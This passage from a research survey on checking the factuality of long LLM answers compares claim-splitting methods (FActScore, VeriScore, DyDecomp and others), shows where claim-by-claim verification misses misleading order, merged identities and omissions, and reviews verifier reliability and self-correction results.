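They measured how often unnecessary detail changed a verdict, using 812 claims from ChatGPT responses. For each rewritten claim that contained more than one fact, they generated an article that supported the original claim but left out one of the added facts, and recorded whether the verdict changed from supported to unsupported. They then read the cases where it changed to see whether the added fact had been necessary. Unnecessary additions changed the verdict in 9.6% of all claims under a simple rewriting prompt and 1.7% under SAFE's stricter prompt. At those rates, a biography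 with 30 claims would have about three claims that could lead to false alarms under the simple prompt, and every two such biographies would have about one under the stricter prompt.

A second experiment measured how much missing detail reduces accuracy, using 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on a page about the right person.

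| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct, all claims | Correct, supported claims | Correct, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original atomic fact | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |

Every kind of added context helped. The simple prompt did best overall, but the last column matters more for correction, and molecular facts did best on it. Even so, the verifier missed about six in ten of the unsupported claims. It was a small model by current standards, and the test set contained only ambiguous names, so the miss rate on ordinary text is probably lower.

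### Leaving out what cannot be checked

VeriScore, a system by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, fiction and opinions. They define a verifiable claim as a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is therefore one claim, although a stricter splitter would divide it into three. VeriScore processes the response one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after to replace pronouns in the claims it extracts.

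Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. But they were told to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. The variation in its output across kinds of text is more informative. It found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in answers to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 in short stories.

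A claim may be hard to check in practice even if it is checkable in principle. When people compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague, such as the claim that a certain journal had published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019, with no details to identify the review.

Filtering also carries a risk, because a discarded claim is never checked. Kartáč and colleagues decided against it for veterinary answers, where uncheckable statements are rare and a missed error could injure an animal. They keep every claim and weight it by how much harm it could do if it were wrong. A wrong dose therefore counts far more than a wrong sample size, whereas FActScore weights all facts equally.

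### Fitting the size to the verifier

If people cannot agree on the right size for a claim, a system could choose the size that its verifier handles best. Lu and colleagues tested this idea by measuring size as atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and one with four facts has atomicity 2. The researchers took FActScore's human-checked facts, merged them in pairs until claims held up to 16 facts, and split some further into fragments such as "String exists". They then measured each verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false".

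The models were most confident at different unit sizes. With retrieved passages as evidence, Llama3-8B was most confident about single facts, a version of Llama-7B about pairs of facts, and a fine-tuned T5-3B about groups of four. All three models are small, and the study does not show whether the strong verifiers of 2026 differ as much.

DyDecomp, a method from Lu and colleagues, learns when to stop splitting claims. At each step, a small network either splits a claim in two or leaves it whole, and its reward is the change in the verifier's confidence. Lu and colleagues report average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy, but the accuracy gain comes only from PerplexityAI's text. On four-fact claims checked against retrieved passages, accuracy on PerplexityAI's text rose from 0.483 with FActScore's prompt to 0.664 with DyDecomp, while accuracy on ChatGPT's text fell from 0.844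 to 0.652.

The scoring rule probably explains much of this difference. A claim counts as true only if all its pieces pass, so DyDecomp, which makes fewer pieces, should have more claims counted as true. That would help more on PerplexityAI's four-fact claims than on ChatGPT's if most of PerplexityAI's were true and most of ChatGPT's were false. Several other splitters scored exactly 0.392 on the first set and 0.835 on the second, which fits this explanation because they would get those scores if the verifier had marked every claim false.

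Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues found the same bias in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) when they tested DyDecomp on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. DyDecomp produced fewer than two pieces per answer, and the verifier then recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. A system that relied on these verdicts to decide what to correct would leave most faulty answers unchanged.

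Their own method trains the model that splits text into claims. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learns from examples written by a much larger model. The smaller model finds the checkable part of a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, notes relations such as cause or time, and lists the claims. It is then trained further with rewards for correct formatting, accurate verdicts from the verifier, and claims that each meet a quality checklist. The table compares results over six test settings using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts.

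| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt, Llama 8B | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| DyDecomp, Llama 70B | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| VeriScore's prompt, Llama 8B | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, Llama 70B, untrained | 8.2 | 71.3 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained Llama 8B | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The splitters that produced a moderate number of claims did best. The trained model beat the larger untrained one by only half a point, so the main benefit of training is that a small model can perform as well as a large one. *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a 7-billion-parameter model that splits a claim into questions, although its tests supply the evidence in advance.

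When Magomere and colleagues rewarded only formatting and the verifier's performance, the model gradually began producing larger claims. Macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on PerplexityAI's text, which resembled the training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM, a set of general-knowledge answers. Adding the worked examples and the checklist raised the FELM score to 67.2, still below the untrained model's score. A claim size tuned to one verifier on one kind of text may therefore not suit another.

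### How often current splitters fail

The faults described above come largely from older systems. Kartáč and colleagues examined how Gemini 3 Flash split 120 randomly chosen segments of veterinary answers into claims. Most segments were about a sentence long, and the model's input also included the preceding text back to the last heading. They found problems in 11 segments: five shifts of meaning, three incomplete splits, two unresolved references and one case of uninformative claims. They found no invented or omitted claims.

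To measure the effect, they corrected the 11 lists by hand and reran the rest of the system. The system's score is the harm-weighted share of claims that the cited excerpts support, from 0 to 1. On average, the score changed by 0.07 for the 11 segments and by 0.006 across all 120.

Averages this small are more reassuring to someone comparing models than to someone correcting an answer. One segment's score fell from 1.000 to 0.733 once its claims were properly split, so the faulty list of claims had hidden an unsupported one, and a refiner would have left that claim uncorrected. If 9% of segments have a problem, an answer with 20 segments will have about two, although most will be harmless. Four of the 11 corrections did not change the score.

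*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports an even lower error rate on biographies and on science and geography answers. Two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 did not stand alone, and three claims were missing from the lists. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked 46 claims from 20 sentences, and the paper concludes that its splitter is reliable. All the samples are small, and in two of the three studies the researchers judged their own systems. The three studies agree, though, that recent models can split ordinary factual prose with few serious errors.

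### Whether there is a best unit

Different verifiers work best with units of different sizes. For correction, a good unit can be false for only one reason but has enough context for someone to look it up. In the veterinary case, this means separating the dose from the interval. In the Curie sentence, the year has to stay with the prize, because a separate claim about 1921 could match Soddy's prize. The right size therefore varies within a single response, so a fixed number of facts per claim is a poor rule.

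Some sentences cannot be split into smaller claims without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. A splitter can extract the fact that Congress impeached Johnson, but the sentence asserts a connection between that event and later practice. Fine-grained feedback is most useful for lists, biographies and reports full of separate facts, and least useful for explanations and arguments, where the smallest unit that keeps the meaning may be the whole sentence.

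## What is lost when claims are checked one by one

Even a perfect list of claims leaves out how the claims relate to one another. The formula in *OpenFActScore* (2025) shows that FActScore depends only on two counts, so the score stays the same if a writer reorders the sentences, joins two of them with a false "because" or leaves out a warning. Feedback based on the same verdicts misses these changes too.

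### True events in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from true statements in a false order. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy then goes out with John. If the account says she went out with John first, the same events suggest that this provoked the violence, which shifts some of the blame to her.

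MontageLie starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each paired with the text it summarises. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, helped turn each summary into four false versions:

1. The model split the summary into a list of events in the order they happened.
2. A program shuffled the list by a set amount.
3. The model wrote a new text one event at a time. Each prompt told it that the next event had happened after all the earlier ones.

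The amount of shuffling is the share of all pairs of events that end up in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order / (n(n − 1)/2)

Ten events form 45 pairs. The false versions that are easiest to detect reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs (36 to 40), and the hardest reverse 5% to 15% (3 to 6). Two people read 200 of the false versions and judged that, at every level of difficulty, at least 94% read smoothly, kept the events unchanged and differed in meaning from the original.

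Zheng and colleagues then measured how well existing evaluators separated true summaries from false ones. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Evaluator | What it judges | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, GPT-4o mini | Claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
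| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, GPT-4o mini | Claims and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

Checking claims one by one was no better than guessing. The same model did almost 14 points better when it read the whole text, even though its instructions were about unsupported facts and did not mention order. Here, judging the whole text uses information that is lost when the text is split into a list of claims.

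The whole-text scores probably understate what a current judge could do. All the models tested are weak by the standards of 2026, and within the Qwen3 family the average rose from 50.9 for the smallest model to 63.5 for the largest. A stronger verifier would not help FActScore in the same way, because the statements it checks are true.

DoveScore, the researchers' own method, adds a check on order. A model sorts the claims into events, such as a resignation, and descriptions that hold at any time, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It checks each claim against the source, then lists the correct events twice, once in the order the source implies and once in the order the response implies. The score is

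DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

S_E is the share of event claims that are correct, S_D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of all claims that are events. S_EO is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. Because the lists follow the order in which events happened, a response that tells a story in flashback should not score lower for doing so.

DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points but the whole-text judge by only about one, and on the hardest versions it did slightly worse than that judge. One reason may be that its formula takes little off for a single swap. Suppose a response makes eight event claims and two descriptive ones, all true, but swaps two neighbouring events. Only one of the 28 pairs of events is in the wrong order, so the score falls from 1 to 0.97, even if the swap turns a victim into a culprit. The two ordered lists are more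 useful for correction than the score, because comparing them shows which events to move.

### One biography of several people

Checking claims one by one can also miss that they are about different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, write a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography gives 1936 as his year of birth and 1970 as his year of death. Wikipedia supports every claim in the text, so its FActScore is 100%, but the text combines two men named Dick Hanley: the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football.

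Chiang and Lee collected 500 names like this, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave the models five retrieved Wikipedia passages per name, often about different people. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both ordinary FActScore and D-FActScore. D-FActScore groups claims that a reader would think describe the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone.

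| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually kept people with the same name apart, whereas Llama's texts nearly always read as the life of one person. Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore, which checks claims separately, but lower on D-FActScore, so checking claims separately can rank models in the wrong order. Llama's score drops 16.4 points from FActScore to D-FActScore, but an automatic version of D-FActScore measured a drop of only 8.9. These are old models and the names were deliberately ambiguous, so the figures do not show how often current models merge people in ordinary use.

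Grouping exposes an error that the refiner would otherwise miss, because "Hanley died in 1970" fails when the verifier has only the swimmer's page. Decontextualisation could also expose it if the splitter rewrote the claim as "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970". But a "refuted" label doesn't show that the date belongs to someone else, so the refiner might look for the swimmer's date of death when the better correction is to describe two people.

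### Claims that contradict or repeat each other

A reliable verifier with good evidence would refute at least one of two contradictory claims, but when the evidence is missing or inconsistent, checking each claim separately can miss the conflict. Suppose a response dates a battle to 1642 in one paragraph and 1644 in another, and the verifier finds nothing about either date. It labels both claims "not enough information", although at least one must be false. If each claim had an independent one-in-two chance of being true before the conflict was considered, there were four equally likely combinations. The conflict rules out the one in which both are true. Each claim is true in only one of the remaining three, so its chance falls to one in three.

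*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) treats every claim and every retrieved passage as a statement that may be true or false. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage with 0.99. A language model estimates whether each passage entails or contradicts a claim and how likely that relation is, and the system combines the estimates.

In the worked example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are true, the weight for the claim being true is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for it being false is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is therefore 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and allowing for a 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises it to 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second weakens the evidence against the claim and raises the claim's probability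 to 0.59.

Marinescu and colleagues tested FactReasoner on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, using Llama-3.1-70B as the underlying model. It reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore. F1 combines the share of claims marked as supported that really are supported with the share of supported claims that the system finds. The version that compared each claim only with its own passages scored 0.71, so the gain came from also using passages retrieved for other claims. Adding links between passages brought no further gain, because most of those passages agreed. The result is good evidence for sharing passages between claims, but it provides little evidence about how well the system handles conflicts.

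Sharing evidence also requires many more comparisons. These biographies average 31 claims, and the system retrieves up to three passages for each, so comparing every claim with every passage may take 31 × 93 = 2,883 comparisons, while a simpler verifier needs 31. FactReasoner also has no direct links between claims, so if no passage mentioned the battle, both dates would keep a probability of 0.5.

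The football answer has the opposite problem, because it makes the same claim twice. Esporte Clube Bahia is the full name of the Salvador club usually called Bahia, which won the 2012 championship. Another entrant, Bahia de Feira, is a different club, based in Feira de Santana. The claims about "Bahia" and "Esporte Clube Bahia" therefore state the same fact and should receive the same verdict, but the corrected answer keeps one and drops the other.

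The likely explanations are that the verifier judged the same fact differently under two names or that the refiner removed a repetition. Inconsistent verdicts would be an error that happened to do no harm, while removing a repetition would be good editing. Chen and colleagues' verifier receives the whole dialogue, including the response, with each claim, so it could have detected the repetition, but none of its three labels is for repetition.

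Repetition also affects whether the correction looks like an improvement. With the two names counted as separate claims, factual precision stayed at one half. If they count as one fact, precision rises from one third to one half. A system could find such repetitions by testing whether each claim entails the other, as FactReasoner already does for passages.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

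In a chain of reasoning, one false claim can undermine the claims that follow from it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to find p + q from points on a straight line. The model correctly finds that the slope is −3/2 and that p = 8. It then solves (q + 5)/11 = −3/2 and gets q = −16.5 instead of −21.5. The last step adds 8 and −16.5 correctly, but the answer, −8.5, is wrong because the value of q is wrong.

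The last step is hard to label because the addition is right but the answer is wrong. If the verifier judges only the addition and marks the step as supported, the refiner may correct q and leave −8.5 as the answer. If the verifier marks the step as refuted, the refiner receives two error reports with no indication that the second error results from the first.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore define coherent factuality for an ordered list of claims. Let X be the question, C the body of accepted knowledge and y₁, …, yₙ the claims. The list is coherently factual if, for every i,

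yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X and C

Their method keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims on which it rests:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rest on it.
2. Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five other answers to the same question.
3. The system removes every claim above a risk threshold and every claim that rests on a removed one.
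4. The researchers set the threshold using answers that people have labelled, so that the remaining claims are coherently factual in a chosen share of new cases, such as 90%.

The third step also removes true claims that the model derived from false ones. A verifier that checks each claim separately would keep them, even though the response no longer gives a valid reason for them.

On competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The model then refined the filtered answers by filling in the gaps. At the strictest setting, this lowered the error rate from the original 28% to 10% when the answers had been filtered by dependence, but only to 26% when claims had been filtered one by one. At the loosest setting, the rates were 14% and 18.8%. This is direct evidence that refiners do better with a coherent set of claims, though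 the two filters may have left different amounts of text, which could explain part of the difference.

One false claim can make the filter remove most of a response. If eight claims form a chain and the third is false, the filter removes that claim and the five that depend on it. For correction, the graph is more useful for showing which steps to recompute once the third claim is fixed. The method also needs a text whose claims build on one another. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because one fact about a person's life seldom follows from another. GPT-4o also had trouble with long arguments, where such a graph would be most useful.

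### Omissions that mislead

An answer could describe red kidney beans as cheap, high in protein and good in salads without adding that raw ones are poisonous. Every claim in it is true, so checking the claims one by one cannot reveal the error, which is the missing warning.

Detecting omissions requires a measure of recall, the share of the needed content that a response includes. Marinescu and colleagues measure recall as the smaller of S/K and 1, where S is the number of supported claims and K is a fixed target, such as the median number of claims in a response. This measure counts true claims regardless of their content, so a response with enough true statements about beans would get the top score even without the warning. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares the response with a list of facts relevant to the question and gives important facts more weight. A missing warning would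 then lower the score, and a refiner could be told what to add.

This method depends on a good list and sensible weights. It also doesn't distinguish omissions that mislead from those that only make an answer shorter. The football answer has poor recall before and after the correction, but the missing names don't mislead the user.

### Connections as claims

Most of these connections could be checked as claims too. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but a splitter could list the causal link as a third claim, which the verifier would refute. It could also list "Amy went out with John before Mike was violent". This works for order, identity and cause, but not for omissions, because the response has no text to extract them from.

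Connections between claims are harder to check when no word states them. A "because" is easy to find, whereas the Amy story implies a cause only through its order. Checking every possible connection also takes a lot of work, since 20 claims form 190 pairs and most of them don't matter. One prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) has a model rate a sentence's complexity, based partly on whether checking it requires chaining two or more facts. A rating like this could help a system limit connection checks to the passages that need them.

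New connections can also appear when a model joins verified claims back into prose. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes biographies made by splitting text into claims and merging selected ones. If both steps were faithful, every resulting claim should have been true, but the measured shares of true claims were 94.4% and 92.7%. In five of 20 sampled texts with errors, merging had introduced the false statement. One merging prompt in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) forbids the model from adding information or reasoning to connect the claims. This should reduce invented causal links, but it also loses any true causal link in the original that the splitter did not list. The refiner used by Chen and colleagues receives the original response and the verdicts, so it can keep the true connections, but its feedback doesn't identify the false ones.

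## How reliable the verdict on each claim is

Under premise 5, a verifier can judge separate claims reliably. A verdict can be wrong because the verifier never found the evidence, which better searching would fix. The verifier can also misjudge evidence it has, and better searching won't fix that.

### From claim to verdict

Most verifiers that use outside evidence work in four steps:

1. Query: the system turns the claim into a search query, often by using the claim's own words.
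2. Retrieval: a search of Wikipedia, the web or a fixed set of documents returns passages, ranked by shared words, by similar meaning or by both.
3. Comparison: a model reads the claim alongside the best few passages.
4. Label: the model marks the claim as supported if the passages state or imply it, as refuted if they contradict it, and otherwise as "not enough information".

A passage saying that 12 teams took part in the 2012 Campeonato Baiano, for example, refutes the claim that 16 did, while a passage that names only the champion neither confirms nor refutes it. A league table with 12 rows also refutes the claim, but the model can detect this only if it counts the rows.

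Some claims can be verified only by combining several passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". To confirm it, a verifier needs one passage stating that Mira founded Acme, one stating that Mira was born in Alder and one stating that Alder is in France. The last passage shares only the content word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim's words may miss it.

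Their experiment separates failures of search from failures of judgement. A small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, checked 293 claims from three standard test sets, reading at most eight passages per claim. At first it searched small collections built from the evidence human annotators had picked out. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, yet accuracy was only 81%, 74% and 65% on the three sets. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66% on the third set.

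When the same model searched the full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan follow-up searches didn't recover the loss. A weak verifier gives many wrong verdicts even when it has the right passages, but stronger verifiers probably do much better, since the auditing model in the financial test by Zhou and colleagues agreed with experts on 92% of verdicts.

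### What "not enough information" means

A claim can be true or false even when the available evidence doesn't settle it, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, accounts for this by instructing its verifier to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it, such as "founded in 1920" when the claim is "founded in 1850". Without this rule, a simple judge treats missing evidence as contradiction and overstates the share of false claims.

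A verifier's failure to settle a claim is little evidence that the claim is false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true, and the verifier fails to settle 20% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 18 true and 2 false claims open, so an open claim is false 10% of the time, the same rate as for all claims. If false claims are harder to settle and half of them stay open, there are 18 true and 5 false open claims. Being left open is then weak evidence that a claim is false, but 78% of the open claims are still true.

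A verdict of "not enough evidence" can also mean that sources conflict. *ElementCheck* instructs its verifier to give this verdict both when nothing confirms part of a claim and when one search result supports a part that another contradicts. A refiner given only this verdict can't tell whether the evidence is missing or conflicting.

The label also doesn't prove that the evidence was missing. In the small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' verifier gave it to 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and for 33 of them the complete evidence was among the passages it read. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself gave no firm verdict. In the other 18 it did, but an automatic safety rule overturned it.

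One of the rules accepts "supported" only if the model has also marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the passage that contradicts this, correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, and then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because of this mismatch, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". That is better than "supported", but it still gives a refiner no indication that the claim is false. On AVeriTeC, the test set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points.

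### When splitting helps the verifier

Splitting a text into claims should make verification easier, because a short claim has fewer details to check. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by comparing a system that splits the text with one that checks it whole. The splitting system searches for evidence on each claim, gives the claim a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores into one label for the text. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of supported and unsupported texts that a system labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

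| Texts | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's split | WICE's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia (WICE) | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia (WICE) | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

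Splitting raised scores by at most about two points and lowered them by as much as nine. Hu and colleagues conclude that it tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones, though VeriScore's moderate splitting also helped GPT-4o-mini. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced one of the verifiers in the table, reports almost no change for GPT-4 when claims are split further, at two to four times the cost.

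Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a trade-off. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, with k₀ for the original text and k_d for the simpler claims. Let e be the chance that one search misleads the verifier, E_r the accumulated chance over all the searches for the separate claims, and E_d the chance that the splitting introduces an error. Then

accuracy without splitting = A(k₀) × (1 − e)

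accuracy with splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error terms separately, so the values here are invented. Suppose e = 0.05, E_r = 0.10 and E_d = 0.05. If a weak verifier's accuracy is 0.60 on whole texts and 0.80 on claims, checking claims raises overall accuracy from 0.57 to 0.68. If a strong verifier's accuracy is 0.90 on whole texts and 0.94 on claims, checking claims lowers overall accuracy from 0.86 to 0.80.

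The effect of splitting a text into claims varied with the length of the text and the number of claims. For texts of one sentence, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of five sentences, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

Errors in splitting answers into claims caused much of the loss in accuracy. When GPT-4o checked FActScore's lists of claims from the ChatGPT answers for errors and rewrote them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0, above its score on the unsplit answers.

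These results count against splitting a text into claims to label the whole text. Correction, however, uses the verdict on each claim, and most of those verdicts can be right even when the combined label is wrong. Errors in splitting and searching harm both uses.

### Evidence that fits the claim

Each claim also needs its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) collected 399 complex rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 claims. Annotators labelled each claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true.

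Its F1 score was 0.564 with the articles alone and no splitting. The researchers then added the list of claims, following each claim with either the same full evidence or only the sentences that the annotators had marked for it. They also supplied true labels, labels predicted by a model, or no labels.

| Labels on the claims | Full evidence repeated for each claim | Each claim with its own evidence |
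|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| No labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |

Splitting the rumour gave a clear gain only with both true labels and matching evidence. That gain is an upper limit, because annotators found the right sentences and their labels reveal part of the answer. Two other collections had neither labels nor matched evidence. Splitting made no significant difference on one and lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on the other.

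The row with predicted labels is closest to ordinary use. Wrong labels did great damage when the evidence was a repeated block of articles, but much less when each claim came with its own few sentences, possibly because the model could detect that a label didn't match the evidence. A refiner might also handle false alarms better if it receives the passage behind each verdict. The comparison is rough because the scores for predicted labels come from a smaller set of claims.

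The kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen's labels with those of a graph neural network, a smaller model trained on the links between posts and articles. The network labelled 35% of the claims "unverified", and Qwen labelled 16% that way. Qwen labelled the claims better overall, yet with matched evidence both sets of labels worked about equally well for judging the rumours (0.584 for the network and 0.596 for Qwen). They conclude that abstaining spreads less error than giving a wrong verdict.

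Neither verifier would be much use for correction. The network found only 4% of the false claims, so a refiner would leave nearly all of them uncorrected. Qwen found 31%, but only 28% of its "false" labels were right. These figures imply that it also flagged about 22% of the claims that were not false, so its detection rate was only 1.4 times its false-alarm rate. In the model of repair and damage above, that is barely enough for a draft in which a quarter of the claims are false. Breaking news is unusually hard, since reporters may not yet have established the facts.

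### Verdicts without outside evidence

A model can also judge its own claims from memory, which takes fewer resources than searching, but this looked unpromising in 2023. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again. Two rounds of this lowered GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%, partly because the wrong options looked plausible and the request to reconsider made the model more likely to choose them.

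Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which prevented a model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% in mathematics. Huang and colleagues also found that Self-Refine's reported gain in writing sentences that include given words came from a weak first prompt. With a clearer prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and refining them lowered the score to 75.1.

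Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed this early work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that the bottleneck was feedback. Models could use reliable feedback but could seldom produce it by themselves. The survey makes an exception for answers that divide into parts, such as a list of politicians born in New York, because checking one name is easier than writing the list. This exception supports fine-grained feedback, and it covers the football answer.

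Newer models gain from rereading their answers, mostly when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback. In one task, SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and it can check a solution by substituting the values. Another task uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The table gives changes as a share of all questions.

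| Model | Task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Logical formulas | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Logical formulas | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expert questions | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Expert questions | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert questions | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and 16% of its wrong answers to right ones, so its accuracy improved only because it had more wrong answers to begin with. A long factual answer from a good model is mostly true, so changing its claims at the same rates would make it less accurate. But Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, and none of these models is among the best of late 2026.

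Models trained to reason at length before answering may gain less from a separate check. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that added correction methods improved DeepSeek's models only marginally, and suggests that these models already correct themselves while they reason.

### Confidence in a response and in its claims

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, examined how models assess their own answers claim by claim. They took long answers from GPT-3.5, two Llama-2 models and two Vicuna models, had GPT-4 split them into claims, and checked each claim with a web search. They then measured each model's confidence in three ways: by asking it for a number, by reading the probability it gives to the word "True", and by testing whether it repeats the claim in other answers to the same question.

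The confidence a model gave to a whole response closely resembled its confidence in the single claim it was surest of. A response with one fact the model is sure of and several guesses can therefore look reliable throughout. Confidence also varied widely among the claims in a response, and a few often scored far below the rest. Both findings favor checking claims separately. However, the average confidence in a response was higher than the average confidence in its claims in only four of the six combinations of dataset and method, and lower in the other two.

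Yuan and colleagues also propose a measure of how well confidence matches truth. For each response they compute

conf = average confidence over its claims

corr = average of (correctness × relevance to the question) over its claims

They sort the N responses into groups by confidence and add up the gaps:

F-ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ|/N) × |mean corr in Bₖ − mean conf in Bₖ|

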